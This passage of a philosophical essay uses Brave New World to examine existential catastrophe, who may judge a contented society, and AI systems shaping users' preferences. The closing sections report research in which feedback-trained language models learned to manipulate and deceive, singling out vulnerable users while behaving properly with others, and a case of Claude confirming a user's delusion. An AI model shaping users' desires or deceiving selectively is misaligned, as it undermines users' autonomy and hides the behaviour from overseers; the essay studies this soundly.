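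This reply works only if the danger never falls. Ord thinks it will, if we are careful. He told Fitch that the present is like a narrow ledge with a steep drop on one side, and that he believes it is the most dangerous period humanity will ever face. People who got past it would have learned to manage their own power and would no longer need a controller like Mond. If the danger is temporary, strict controls might be worth having for a century or two, but a permanent loss would be a great deal to accept in order to survive it. Mond cannot find out whether the danger has passed, because he has stopped the research and debate that might show it.

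Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb for decisions like these, called Maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Under this rule, the choice depends heavily on whether we call the World State a catastrophe. If we say it is not, it has a 100 per cent chance of being OK, and we should choose it over an open future with even a 1 per cent risk of extinction. If we say it is, it has no chance of being OK, and we should prefer an open future even with a 99 per cent risk of extinction. Yet on the figures above, that open future would be worth 0.005 and the World State twenty times as much, so it would be better not to base the decision on the label.

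*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, rejects Maxipok for a similar reason. In their example, terrorists have acquired biological weapons that could kill everybody. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also make the future 5 per cent less valuable for ever by locking in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity. Under Maxipok, we should choose the government, even though the expected value of the future is higher without it (0.99 against 0.95).

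They also separate the value an action adds by making catastrophe less likely from the value it adds or removes by changing how good the future is if we avoid one. In the first row of the table, Mond's government adds 0.1 by removing the risk of extinction, which is the only effect his talk of anthrax bombs covers. It also removes 0.4 by turning a future worth 0.5 into one worth 0.1, so the world is 0.3 worse off.

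Bostrom's rule would be safe to follow if almost every possible future were either excellent or nearly worthless, because then only avoiding the worthless ones would matter. One argument for this view is that any decent civilization will eventually work out what is best and do it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that a dictator might learn what was valuable and not care, or might avoid learning it so that he wouldn't change his mind. Mond comes close to both when he bans *Othello* and suppresses the biology paper.

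His two options also leave out MacAskill and Assadi's recommendation to delay irreversible decisions, or to set dates when people must vote again on major laws and treaties. The survivors of the war could have set up a world government to control weapons, with powers that lapsed every twenty years unless people voted to renew them. Suppose this cut the risk of extinction to 5 per cent and slightly reduced the value of the future, from 0.5 to 0.45. The temporary government would then be worth about 0.43, more than the open future's 0.4 and far more than the World State. Temporary powers often become permanent, so the main risk would be that the Controllers refused to hold the vote.

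### How much a pleasant future can miss

The last row of the table seems to support Mond. Its figures come from *Better Futures*, in which MacAskill (2025) puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80 per cent, but thinks a future in which we survive will probably be less than a tenth as good as the best we could manage. If the open future is worth only 0.08, the World State doesn't have to be very good to beat it.

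By contrast, MacAskill thinks we could gain more by improving the future than by making survival certain. He supposes that we have an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and that the future would then be worth 10 per cent of the best possible. Making survival certain would add 2 per cent of the best possible value. Leaving the risk alone and making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. He would think Mond gave up the larger gain to secure the smaller one.

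The World State is also unlikely to be worth as much as 0.1 on MacAskill's scale. He and Fin Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia", which MacAskill and Assadi imagine as a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy, free to live as they like, at peace and still making discoveries. MacAskill thinks even this might be only a small fraction as good as the best feasible future, and that the gap between the two might be far greater than the gap between our world and the utopia. The World State has two billion people, so even if they were just as happy, someone who adds up everyone's welfare would count it as a fiftieth as good as the utopia. It would then be worth much less than 0.08, and the open future would again be better.

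That argument depends on counting people, and many philosophers don't think a world is better just because it contains more of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give another reason to expect most futures to fall short, which is that a future's value may be the product of several factors. Suppose a society scores 1 each for peace, health, wealth and pleasure, but 0.1 for freedom. The average of the five scores is 0.82, but their product is only 0.1. Mond averages, so he thinks the World State is a good trade. Many people's reaction to it is more like multiplying. They don't think Lenina's comforts make up for her sleep-teaching, and they think the sleep-teaching makes the comforts themselves worth less.

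A future that scores below 0.1 on this scale can still be good. One contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best could still be far better than today's world, and that all its joy, freedom and discovery would be real. This supports the common-sense utopia more than the World State, which has the joy but very little of the freedom or discovery.

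MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best future would be like, so he doesn't want anyone to pick one and build it. He suggests aiming for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can find its own way to a very good future. In a viatopia, the risk of extinction would be very low, many moral views could flourish, many futures would remain possible, and people would think carefully before making major decisions. The World State meets the first condition better than we do, but the Controllers designed it to fail the others.

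### Critics of the "potential" standard

Some critics object to judging societies by how much potential they lose. The philosopher Émile Torres, who used to work on existential risk, argued in a 2021 essay, "Against Longtermism", that Bostrom and Ord use "potential" to mean redesigning ourselves, spreading through space and creating as much total value as possible. On this reading, a people who turned all this down would have suffered an existential catastrophe, even if they lived in peace.

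The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* makes the same objection more vividly. It claims that longtermists, who think improving the far future is a top moral priority, would regard an ecologically balanced paradise lasting hundreds of millions of years as a catastrophe on a par with nuclear war. There is some truth in this. The EA Forum entry says that, for a classical utilitarian, a world that permanently gave everyone the life of today's most privileged people might count as a dystopia, because it would miss most of the value it could have had.

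If these critics are right, the standard gives the wrong reason for condemning the World State. By this standard, the World State is bad because the Controllers stopped technological progress, and a kind and equal society of contented farmers would be bad for the same reason. Readers who are horrified by the Epsilons are not reacting to humanity's failure to settle other galaxies.

The objection is strongest against Bostrom's 2013 classes, since he defined permanent stagnation in terms of technology. It is weaker against Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who use "value" to mean whatever we care about and want in the world. Someone who cares most about peace, equality and a healthy planet could score the farmers' paradise close to 1 and the World State close to 0. Choosing not to change a way of life also differs from being unable to change it. The farmers would keep their potential as long as their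 children could leave the farm, whereas teachers in the World State make sure that children never want to leave.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp would probably not be satisfied by a neutral definition of existential catastrophe. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that people who study existential risk have not defined their terms precisely or made enough room for the variety of human values. In the later book version, they say that definitions based on expected value are more abstract than Bostrom's original ones but very similar to them. They are right that a neutral definition does not guarantee neutral use, because anyone who applies it has to fill in the values, and the people who have most often done so prefer large, technologically advanced futures.

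Cremer and Kemp also worry that almost any exceptional action to prevent a catastrophe can look justified if the whole future of humanity is at stake. Bostrom himself argued in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) that if scientists discovered an easy way to destroy civilization, preventing disaster might require effective global government and very intrusive policing, though he recognised that these would bring their own dangers. This is uncomfortably close to Mond's case, since the Controllers believed they were saving the world from destruction when they gassed the culture fans.

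Ord acknowledged to Fitch that people who really believed they must never fail might create institutions that overreach, and so reduce humanity's potential in a different way without realizing it. Mond's government is an extreme example, although Mond knows that it reduces humanity's potential.

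## Who is entitled to call a contented society a catastrophe?

Whichever definition of existential catastrophe we use, somebody has to judge how good life in the World State is. The citizens approve of it, but the state taught them to. Outsiders disapprove because of standards they learned from parents, teachers and books that they didn't choose either. If we discount Lenina's opinion because of where she got it, we seem to have to discount our own.

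In chapter 17 of Huxley's novel, the Savage says that it is natural to believe in God, and Mond answers that "one believes things because one has been conditioned to believe them".

The Savage's history supports Mond. When he was about twelve, he found an old volume of Shakespeare on his mother's bedroom floor. He already hated her lover Popé, but the lines he half understood "gave him a reason for hating Popé" and made the hatred more real. Later he stabbed Popé in bed, with a speech from *Hamlet* running through his head. As an adult he answers most situations with a quotation, much as Lenina answers them with a slogan. In a report to Mond, Bernard cites the Savage's attachment to his ugly, ageing mother as an example of early conditioning overcoming the natural impulse to recoil from her.

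One way to decide whose judgment to trust is to ask what each person would have said if the facts had been different. Approval is weak evidence if people would approve either way. Suppose we think a society is equally likely to be good or bad for its members, and that 99 per cent of them would approve of it if it were good. If conditioning would lead 97 per cent to approve of a bad one too, a member's approval raises the probability that the society is good from 50 per cent to only 50.5. In a society where people can compare and complain, perhaps 90 per cent would approve of a good arrangement and 30 per cent of a bad one, so a member's approval would raise the probability to 75 per cent.

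Much of what the Savage says also fails this test. He calls the feely that Lenina takes him to "base" and "ignoble", but he would say the same about casual sex in the best society imaginable. His disgust at the rows of twins in the factory is better evidence, because he came to London wanting to admire it. As a child he was happiest when Linda told him about the Other Place, where nobody was lonely or sad, and he lay in bed thinking of London and Heaven together. He was overjoyed when Bernard offered to take him there.

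We can put the same question to Huxley's readers. Many people were horrified by the idea of conceiving babies in glass, but far fewer objected once healthy children had been born that way. Their views depended partly on how the children turned out. Nothing has made people more willing to accept starving embryos of oxygen. So outsiders need opinions that could still change if they learned something new, not an upbringing that nobody influenced.

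Mond relies on this standard himself, though he might call it just another outsider's. He bans the biology paper because it could make "the more unsettled minds among the higher castes" lose their faith in happiness. So he expects that some of his own citizens would judge their society differently if they knew more.

### People who have known both

In *Utilitarianism*, Mill said that people who know two pleasures should judge which is better, and he thought the same test could settle which of two ways of life is better to live. The judges must be equally capable of enjoying both, and they must set aside consequences and any feeling of moral obligation. If they disagree, the majority decides, and Mill thought its decision was final. He argued that we have no other method even for simple comparisons, since we can find out which of two pains is sharper only by asking people who have felt both.

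**Linda** has the longest experience of both societies. She worked in the Fertilizing Room in London, then spent more than twenty years in Malpais, the pueblo on the Reservation. She prefers London without hesitation. When she meets Lenina, she strokes Lenina's acetate sleeve and weeps, remembering the floodlit Abortion Centre in Chelsea, evening flights home from Stoke Poges, and hot baths.

But Linda knew pueblo life only as an outcast, so she was a poor judge of what it had to offer. The other women drove her away from the weaving when she broke something, and she thought the rules about marriage were mad. She leafed through the Shakespeare and thought it "full of nonsense". She did value having a son, which London had taught her to find obscene. Although she sometimes hit John and blamed him for trapping her, she told Lenina that he had been a great comfort and that she didn't know what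 she would have done without him. She called him a comfort again in front of the Director and a roomful of laughing people.

Linda does not go back to golf and dancing when she returns to London. No one there wants to see her, and she spends her last weeks in bed on soma. The best part of her visions is Popé, her lover on the Reservation, making love to her, "only much more so".

**The Savage** is an even less suitable judge by Mill's rules. He refuses soma and hates the one feely he attends, so he cannot compare these pleasures as someone who enjoys them. He also prefers many things because he thinks he ought to. He has never fully belonged to either society. The men of the pueblo threw stones at him to keep him out of their initiation ceremony, and in London he suffers because nobody will leave him alone.

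One of his judgments does pass, his preference for skilled work over idleness. He has known both, and he plainly likes the work better. At fifteen he spent a day by the river learning to make a clay pot and felt an "intense, absorbing happiness". Years later, after weeks in London with nothing to do but press switches, he carves a bow at the lighthouse and finds himself singing. Duty doesn't explain his enjoyment, because he feels guilty as soon as he notices it and goes off to whip himself.

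Mond has read Shakespeare, done real physics and lived with every comfort the World State offers. He says that he "preferred" becoming a Controller to continuing his research on an island, but a moment later he says that "one can't consult one's own preference" and that he chose to serve other people's happiness rather than his own. Mill asks judges to ignore consequences, but Mond based his choice almost entirely on them. When he thinks only about what he enjoys, he misses science. After banning the biology paper, he thinks what fun it would be "if one didn't have to think about happiness".

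Helmholtz comes closest to the judge Mill wanted. He has had plenty of sport, women and success, and nobody told him that poetry was better. When the Savage reads him Shakespeare's poem about the phoenix and the turtle-dove, he turns pale and trembles with a feeling that is new to him. He doesn't pretend to admire all of Shakespeare, and laughs until he cries when Juliet begs her mother not to make her marry Paris, because a girl with a mother seems to him both obscene and absurd. But Helmholtz has never had a family or lived outside the World State, so he can compare poetry with the feelies but can't compare the World State with another society.

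Three of the four would therefore choose Shakespeare over the feelies, which Mill would count as a majority. There is no majority on the larger question of where to live. Linda chooses London, Mond chooses it for other people, Helmholtz accepts an island that the World State runs, and the Savage wants to be alone. When the Savage can't bear London, he asks Mond to let him go to the islands rather than back to Malpais.

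Mill's explanation for people like Linda was that the capacity for nobler feelings is "a very tender plant", which dies from neglect as easily as from hostility. He thought people who settle for lower pleasures have usually lost the ability to enjoy the higher ones, so they aren't really choosing between them. This is plausible, but it could make his test circular. If we treat a preference for the feelies as proof that someone can't appreciate Shakespeare, no competent judge can ever prefer the feelies. We need separate evidence of incompetence, and in Linda's case we have some, because she barely looked at the book. We then have to be just as strict with the Savage, who refused soma in London.

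These four people may disagree because they have had very different experiences, so their disagreement doesn't show that there is no right answer. Their testimony is probably most trustworthy where it goes against their upbringing. Linda's love of hot baths and the Savage's love of chastity are what we would expect from theirs. Linda's comfort in her son, Helmholtz's excitement at the poem and Mond's regret are better evidence, because the state had spent years teaching all three to feel otherwise. The Savage also concedes to Mond that civilization has "some very nice things", such as the music in the air.

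This evidence is limited because Huxley invented the witnesses. He could have written a believable story about a man from the pueblo who tried soma, liked it and never regretted it.

There are real cases too. In 1753 Benjamin Franklin wrote to a friend that Native American children raised by colonists would visit their relatives once and never return. He added that colonists captured young by Native Americans often ran back to their captors after their families had ransomed them. If he was right, people from two different societies ended up preferring the same life, which is much better evidence than one group's loyalty to its own. But Franklin was relying on anecdotes, and historians have found many captives who went home and stayed.

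### Did anyone choose it?

Mond could avoid the question of who is entitled to judge if the people who founded the World State had freely agreed to it. In chapter 16 he suggests that they did, when he tells Helmholtz and the Savage that after the war people were ready to have "even their appetites controlled". But the fuller history he gives the students in chapter 3 hardly supports this claim.

Before the war, reformers proposed the main institutions of the World State one at a time, and free societies refused them all. Two scientists, Pfitzner and Kawaguchi, had worked out how to grow babies outside the womb, but governments wouldn't consider the technique because of Christianity. The English Parliament banned sleep-teaching after speeches about "liberty of the subject". The caste system was "constantly proposed, constantly rejected", which Mond blames on democracy. The people who refused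 these proposals had never lived under such arrangements, so they weren't competent judges in Mill's sense, but they were the last who could consider them in peace and say no.

According to Mond, the war and the economic collapse left people with a choice between World Control and destruction. The survivors may well have welcomed any government that could stop the fighting and feed them. Mond says in chapter 16 that the control of science began at this time, and people who had lived through anthrax bombs would have had good reason to accept it, but accepting that control is very different from accepting the Hatchery.

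When the Controllers tried to control people's appetites by making consumption compulsory, they ended up killing about 2,800 of those who refused. Mond had little reason to invent this for an audience of admiring students, so it is more believable than his remark to the Savage that people were ready to accept anything after the war. Perhaps both are true, and people were ready in the first months after the war but not later.

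Even sincere agreement in those first months would have counted for little. Courts can set aside a bargain a rescuer has forced on the crew of a sinking ship, because people about to drown will agree to almost anything. The crew may still have been right to accept the bargain, and the survivors may have been right to accept the Controllers. But we can't treat the survivors' agreement as considered approval of everything the Controllers did afterwards.

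After the massacres, the Controllers turned to Conditioning and to propaganda against natural birth. Soma went on sale in A.F. 184, about thirty-four years after the war, when someone who was twenty at its end would have been in their mid-fifties. Many people who remembered the old world must have lived to see the new one. Mond never says that they came to accept it, only that the slower methods were "infinitely surer".

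A founding generation can agree only for itself. Thomas Jefferson argued in a 1789 letter that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated that any constitution should lapse after nineteen years, when most of the adults who had adopted it would be dead. Few countries have followed his advice, and most people live under laws they never voted for. But they can usually campaign to change those laws, sometimes successfully, whereas the Controllers' successors inherited a population raised not to want change.

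Consent is not evidence for a policy when people were designed to give it. If a government put a drug in the water that made everyone vote yes, we would ignore the result, even if the voters were sincere, because the same process would have produced just as many votes for the opposite policy. Lenina's contentment still matters. She would suffer if somebody took her world away, so a reformer would have to go gently. But her contentment is not evidence that the Controllers were right to make her that way.

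One group did ask for the World State. After the civil war on Cyprus, the 3,000 surviving Alphas "unanimously petitioned" the Controllers to govern them again. They resembled Mill's judges in having lived both with and without the Controllers, but the only self-government they had known had ended in a war that killed most of their neighbours. Like the survivors of the Nine Years' War, they had only one offer of peace. They were also products of the Hatchery, and any settlers who would have voted differently may have been among the dead.

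### Turning the question round

Outsiders also have reason to doubt their own judgment because people tend to prefer what they already have. The economist Jack Knetsch gave students either a mug or a bar of chocolate at random, then offered each student a swap. About 90 per cent of each group kept what they had been given. If our attachment to our own world works the same way, we may dislike Huxley's only because we are reluctant to swap.

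Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to detect this kind of bias. Under their rule, as quoted in the EA Forum's *The reversal test*, someone who thinks that changing a quantity would have bad consequences overall should consider changing it in the opposite direction. If they think that would be bad too, they have to explain why the present amount is best. Most quantities could take a wide range of values and only a few of those are the best available, so it would be a coincidence if we already had one of them. In the example from LessWrong's *reversal test*, people who object to longer lives should either want shorter ones or have strong reasons for thinking that the current length is ideal.

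We can apply the test to ourselves first. Some readers object to the World State because it removes pain, and they think we need our sorrows. They need to say whether they would like more of them. Few would bring back smallpox, so they need to explain why medicine should have removed as much pain as it has and no more. Readers who object to the state shaping people's desires have an easier time. Many of them would like governments and advertisers to do less of it than they do now, so they don't have to defend the present amount.

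We can also apply the test to the citizens of the World State by asking whether they have reason to move to our world. Because Mond says that "every change is a menace to stability", he has to explain why eight-ninths of the population should belong below the water line, rather than seven-ninths, and why seven and a half hours is the right working day. He can point to Ireland as evidence against a much shorter day, but he mentions no trial of a seven-hour day or of slightly more oxygen for Epsilon embryos. The test therefore gives him reason to experiment with small steps in our direction.

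It doesn't give Lenina reason to come and live here. She would lose soma, painless ageing and most of what she enjoys, and gain freedoms she has learned not to want. Linda went through a harsher version of this move, and it ruined her. Bostrom and Ord accept that the costs or risks of a transition can justify keeping things as they are. But those costs fall on people who have already been conditioned, so they don't justify conditioning the next batch of embryos, who could grow up wanting what our world offers.

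The test also works badly here because it requires a single quantity we can raise or lower, whereas the two worlds differ in many ways. We might want the World State's medicine without its castes, and a verdict on the whole package would hide that preference. A more serious problem is that the people judging change along with the quantity. Someone can judge the prospect of living to 120 by the standards they hold today, but a person who moves a long way towards the World State will acquire its standards on the way and then approve of having moved.

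This undermines a stronger version of the reversal test, which Bostrom and Ord call the double reversal test. They imagine that a chemical in the water is about to make everyone less intelligent, and that people accept a treatment to cancel the effect. Years later the chemical disappears, so the treatment will now leave people cleverer than they were before. If nobody wants to reverse the treatment, that suggests it would have been a good idea even without the chemical.

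The history of the World State follows the same pattern. War threatened to destroy everyone, the Controllers introduced Conditioning to prevent that, and centuries later, with no enemy left, hardly anyone wants to stop. By the same reasoning, Conditioning would have been a good idea even without the war. But any treatment that makes people fond of it will pass this test, including an addictive drug. Bostrom and Ord's example is convincing because their treatment leaves people at least as able to judge it as they were before, whereas Conditioning leaves them less able.

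### What people say they would trade

Surveys can show how much people in our own world value happiness compared with other things. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's experience machine. He asked 72 students to imagine that their lives so far had been a simulation, and to choose whether to stay in it or go back to reality. Each student read one of three versions. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay, compared with 87 per cent of those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail and half of those told they were really rich artists living in Monaco.

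With about 24 students in each group, the exact percentages mean little. But if people cared above all about living in reality, we would expect far more of the students to have left. Many seem to value the life they know, real or not, so we should not be surprised or feel superior when Lenina wants to keep hers.

Larger surveys have covered more ordinary choices. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues gave about 2,700 Americans pairs of options. One pair was a job paying $80,000 a year that left time for seven and a half hours' sleep, and a job paying $140,000 that left time for only six. People said which they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. The two answers matched about 83 per cent of the time. When they differed, the reasons included a sense of purpose,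 control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status.

In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), members of the same team asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between combinations of small improvements in different parts of their lives, and used the choices to estimate how much weight people gave each part. Happiness and life satisfaction ranked high, but so did family, health, security, freedom and living by one's own values.

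Mond could welcome some of this, since the respondents mostly choose what they expect to make them happy and care a great deal about health and security, which he provides. But they also value freedom and family for their own sake, so a government that made them happy by taking those away would not be giving them what they want. The evidence is also limited, because the choices were hypothetical, the respondents were American, and the improvements were small. Someone who would give up a little happiness for a little more freedom might still give up a lot of freedom to escape a war.

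These answers are harder to apply to people who would answer differently. A survey of Deltas would probably rank soma first and leave freedom out, and American opinions can't show that the Deltas are wrong about what they enjoy. The surveys bear more directly on the decision to create Deltas, since people like the respondents would have to make it and the Deltas don't yet exist to be asked. Even so, the respondents' preferences don't settle the matter. Parents who love music may hope for musical children, but a child who grows up preferring football has not had a worse life for that reason alone.

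Surveying the exiles on Mond's islands would be more useful, because they know the World State from the inside and have since had the chance to think for themselves. They grew up with soma, the feelies and sleep-teaching, and now they have independent neighbours and freedom to argue. Mond calls their exile a reward, but Huxley doesn't tell us whether any of them ever asked to come back.

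## What does the novel imply for judging a future that AI has made people like?

Mond says that people other than the exiles get what they want and never want what they can't get. The Controllers achieved this partly by supplying golf and soma, and partly by limiting what people would think to ask for. Limiting people's wants took hatcheries, nurses and years of recorded slogans. AI systems that talk to people every day might limit our wants too, without that equipment and without anyone having decided that they should.

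The reason lies in how companies train these systems. To train a chatbot, they commonly ask people to compare its answers, build a model that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. Companies that run video feeds do something similar with clicks. A high score may mean that a user got what she wanted, or that she came to want what she was getting. If changing her wants is easier than satisfying them, training will tend to favour whatever changes them. This is usually called preference shaping.

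In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, can change. Engineers usually assume that this function is fixed. In the model, it depends on the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how he judges things, such as his tastes, beliefs and moods. The AI system's actions can change that state.

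In one of their examples, a system can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which will turn him into a believer. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he scores the first exposure at −100. Once he believes them, he enjoys them and scores each later exposure at 100. After three exposures the total is 100 and rising. A system that adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, and plans more than two steps ahead, will therefore always convert him.

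They also proved a more general result. Suppose a system can change a person permanently, and in the long run the changed person would be more satisfied, on average, than the original could have been. A system that plans far enough ahead will then always score better by changing the person. Mond, who plans centuries ahead, is in much the same position.

Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow, so a system that plans only for today will choose it and one that plans further ahead won't. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

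The World State's rulers meant to shape people's desires, and Mond can tell the Savage exactly what they gave up to do it. If a company's training happens to reward its AI system for changing people, there may be nobody who intended the change or remembers what the users used to want. Every Beta also hears the same lessons, which stop when she grows up, whereas an AI assistant can keep adapting to one person for as long as they use it.

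Other differences are reassuring. The Controllers got the result they wanted, whereas engineers who notice the problem can change what they reward. An adult who starts using an assistant already has desires, so we can compare the result with what she wanted before. We can't do that for a Delta, because the state began shaping him in the bottle.

### One change, scored three ways

Suppose Ruth decides in January that she wants to play a Chopin nocturne by the end of the year, and she asks an AI assistant for help. Her chance of success is 0.3 if she practises alone and 0.6 if the assistant coaches her (these numbers are invented). But the assistant could also steer her towards an app that lights up the keys for simple tunes, and praise her for using it until she prefers it to the nocturne. She would then stop practising the nocturne, and the assistant would have a 0.95 chance of giving her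 what she now wanted.

| What the assistant does | Chance that Ruth gets what she wanted in January | Chance that she gets what she wants in December |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Coaches her | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Leads her to prefer the app | 0 | 0.95 |

Coaching scores 0.6 whether we judge by Ruth's original desires or by the ones she ends up with, while changing her scores 0 by her original desires and 0.95 by the new ones. If the company surveys its users in December, Ruth will probably say she is delighted.

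Suppose that when an attempt to change Ruth fails, she goes back to practising alone with a 0.3 chance. Trying to change her still gives the better expected December score if it works a little under half the time. If coaching gave Ruth a 0.97 chance, the assistant would gain nothing by changing her. Its incentive to change users is strongest with the most ambitious ones, like Helmholtz, whose strongest desire is very hard to satisfy.

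Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious rule to prevent this. A system may do something only if every self the person could become would think the result at least as good as having no system. The Ruth of January would object to losing the nocturne, so the rule forbids changing her. The rule allows the coaching because she would welcome it, and the Ruth who prefers the app would have no reason to mind it, since she would get no light-up tunes either way. This seems right.

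But it fails if the story changes slightly. Suppose the Ruth who prefers the app would consider a year of scales a waste of her evenings. She would then think coaching worse than nothing, and the assistant would have to leave Ruth alone. It would be obeying the objection of someone who will exist only if the assistant creates her. Carroll and colleagues accept that their rule is very conservative, and that in many settings it permits only doing nothing.

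They compare eight ways of scoring and find a fault in each. Using only a person's original desires can lock him into them, though it sounds safest. They imagine Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses his own unhealthy habits of thought. A chatbot that serves Charlie as he was on the first day will encourage those habits, even if he would have come to question them. They also adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet although it won't make him happy. A system that serves the young Derek's ambition will make him a poet and keep him writing poetry even though he has come to hate it.

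We could instead judge by the desires people would have developed without the system, but that gives up on helping anyone to develop better ones. Or we could treat one version of the person as the authority, but then somebody has to choose which. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer, but they are cautiously optimistic because people often manage to help friends who are changing without having a theory of how to do it.

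Mond judges his society by whether the adults who come out of the Hatchery have what they want, and that standard favours changing people more than any other.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) tested whether training produces the behaviour that the mathematics predicts. Language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, which would make the problem hard for a company to spot. The experiment shows that training can reward manipulation, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how easily real people would be manipulated.

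Other researchers have considered influencing people on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) examines ways to influence the people who give feedback so that their preferences fit engineers' mathematical assumptions and the training works better.

### What AI has done to its users so far

The best experiment on real people is about companionship. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran two randomised trials with 3,534 people in Britain. They adjusted the internal workings of an existing language model to raise or lower its friendliness by measured amounts. The friendliest version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and acted as if it cared about the relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one of five versions for five to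 ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The others had a single conversation, so that the researchers could isolate the effects of repetition.

After each conversation, people rated the model on scales from 0 to 100. On average they rated the friendly versions 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones and 5.4 points more likeable, but no more helpful. The lead in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth. Meanwhile, people grew more attached. Their sadness when conversations ended rose by almost 2 points a week across all versions, slightly faster for the friendly ones. With the friendly versions, sadness was 6 points higher, and reliance on the model, which included acting on its advice, was 2.7 points higher.

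Kirk and colleagues found that people enjoyed the friendly versions of the AI less as time went on but were still more inclined to seek out AI companionship in future. They describe this as a separation between wanting and liking. It is a weaker form of the effect of Parfit's imaginary drug, which gives no pleasure but leaves people craving more. Soma is different because Lenina likes it every time she takes it.

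These effects are small, and some may be harmless. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and many of us would miss anything we had used every day for a month. Letting the model remember earlier conversations made no difference to how much people liked it, and four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health. People also preferred moderate warmth to the friendliest version.

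The experiment used a research model, but Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models that companies released between 2023 and 2025. This kind of friendliness rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was a little over a quarter of the way from their unadjusted model to their friendliest one.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to false beliefs, to value judgments that were not really their own, or to actions that did not fit their values. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, they had a Claude model classify the conversations. In tests, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

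Severe risks were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 could have severely distorted someone's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion that spies were following the user. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent. Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had actually adopted distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 2,100, and had acted against their values in about one in 5,600. Some users sent romantic messages that Claude had written, then regretted it and told Claude "it wasn't me".

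The researchers found no case in which a user's values had clearly changed. This result matters most for a comparison with the World State, because Conditioning changes people's values. But it is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers could detect such a change only if the user showed in the same conversation that something had gone wrong, and they warn that people can lose themselves gradually without noticing. The same method would have found nothing wrong with Lenina, who never regrets the slogans she was conditioned to repeat.

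Sharma and colleagues also found support for the incentive that Carroll and colleagues described. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that carried moderate or severe risks. A model trained to recognise helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes rated the riskier answer higher. A company that trained its assistant on such ratings could therefore make it worse without meaning to. The researchers add that people may like to defer to someone else, which would be a different problem. Risky conversations became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say why, and the kind of people who gave feedback may have changed.

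There is more evidence about AI's effect on beliefs than on wants. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), direct evidence that companies use AI products to shape people's preferences for profit "remains limited". The same review lists studies in which messages written by language models shifted people's views on policy about as much as messages by ordinary people did. In others, biased assistants and writing tools moved users' opinions, even against their own party's politics. Conversations with AI have also lastingly weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, so the technology that could convert Bob might also be able to reverse his conversion.

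All this is far weaker than Conditioning. The people in the main companionship trial were adults who had agreed to take part, and they talked to the model for at most about three and a half hours in total. They ended up a few points more attached to it on a 100-point scale. Lenina's generation heard their slogans in their sleep for years, as children, with nobody to contradict them. The trial and the study of Claude show that companies could profit from such effects and that small ones already occur. They don't show that AI has given anybody a new set of values, or what ten or twenty years of daily use would do.

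### A life lived on instructions

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes a section on the indirect effects of AI. In it, he asks whether people might end up as puppets, with an AI system watching everything they do and telling them what to do and say at every moment. He thinks this might lead to a "good" life, "but one that lacks freedom or any pride of accomplishment".

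He spends one sentence on it. It is one of several possibilities he raises as questions, along with a new religion invented by AI and widespread addiction to talking to AI. He doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, but he does say how they could arise without a tyrant, through "normal business incentives and nominally consensual transactions". That is close to the mechanism Carroll and colleagues describe.

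Amodei gives much more space to deliberate control. He thinks an assistant that knew someone for years could shape all of that person's opinions, and that governments could use such systems to keep their populations loyal. He also worries about AI companies, which could use their products to brainwash their customers. The novel he mentions in this part of the essay is *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

His remedy for the gentler danger is to make sure AI systems have users' long-term interests at heart, "in a way thoughtful people would endorse". This is sensible, but Mond could say the same of his own work, since he is thoughtful and believes he knows people's interests better than they do. Sharma and colleagues, some of them from the same company, think people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an assistant that replaces the user's judgments with its own may disempower her even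 if it is well intended. Their view fits the novel better. But a system that never offered a judgment would be little use to Ruth if she asked whether her playing was any good.

### Every good teacher does it

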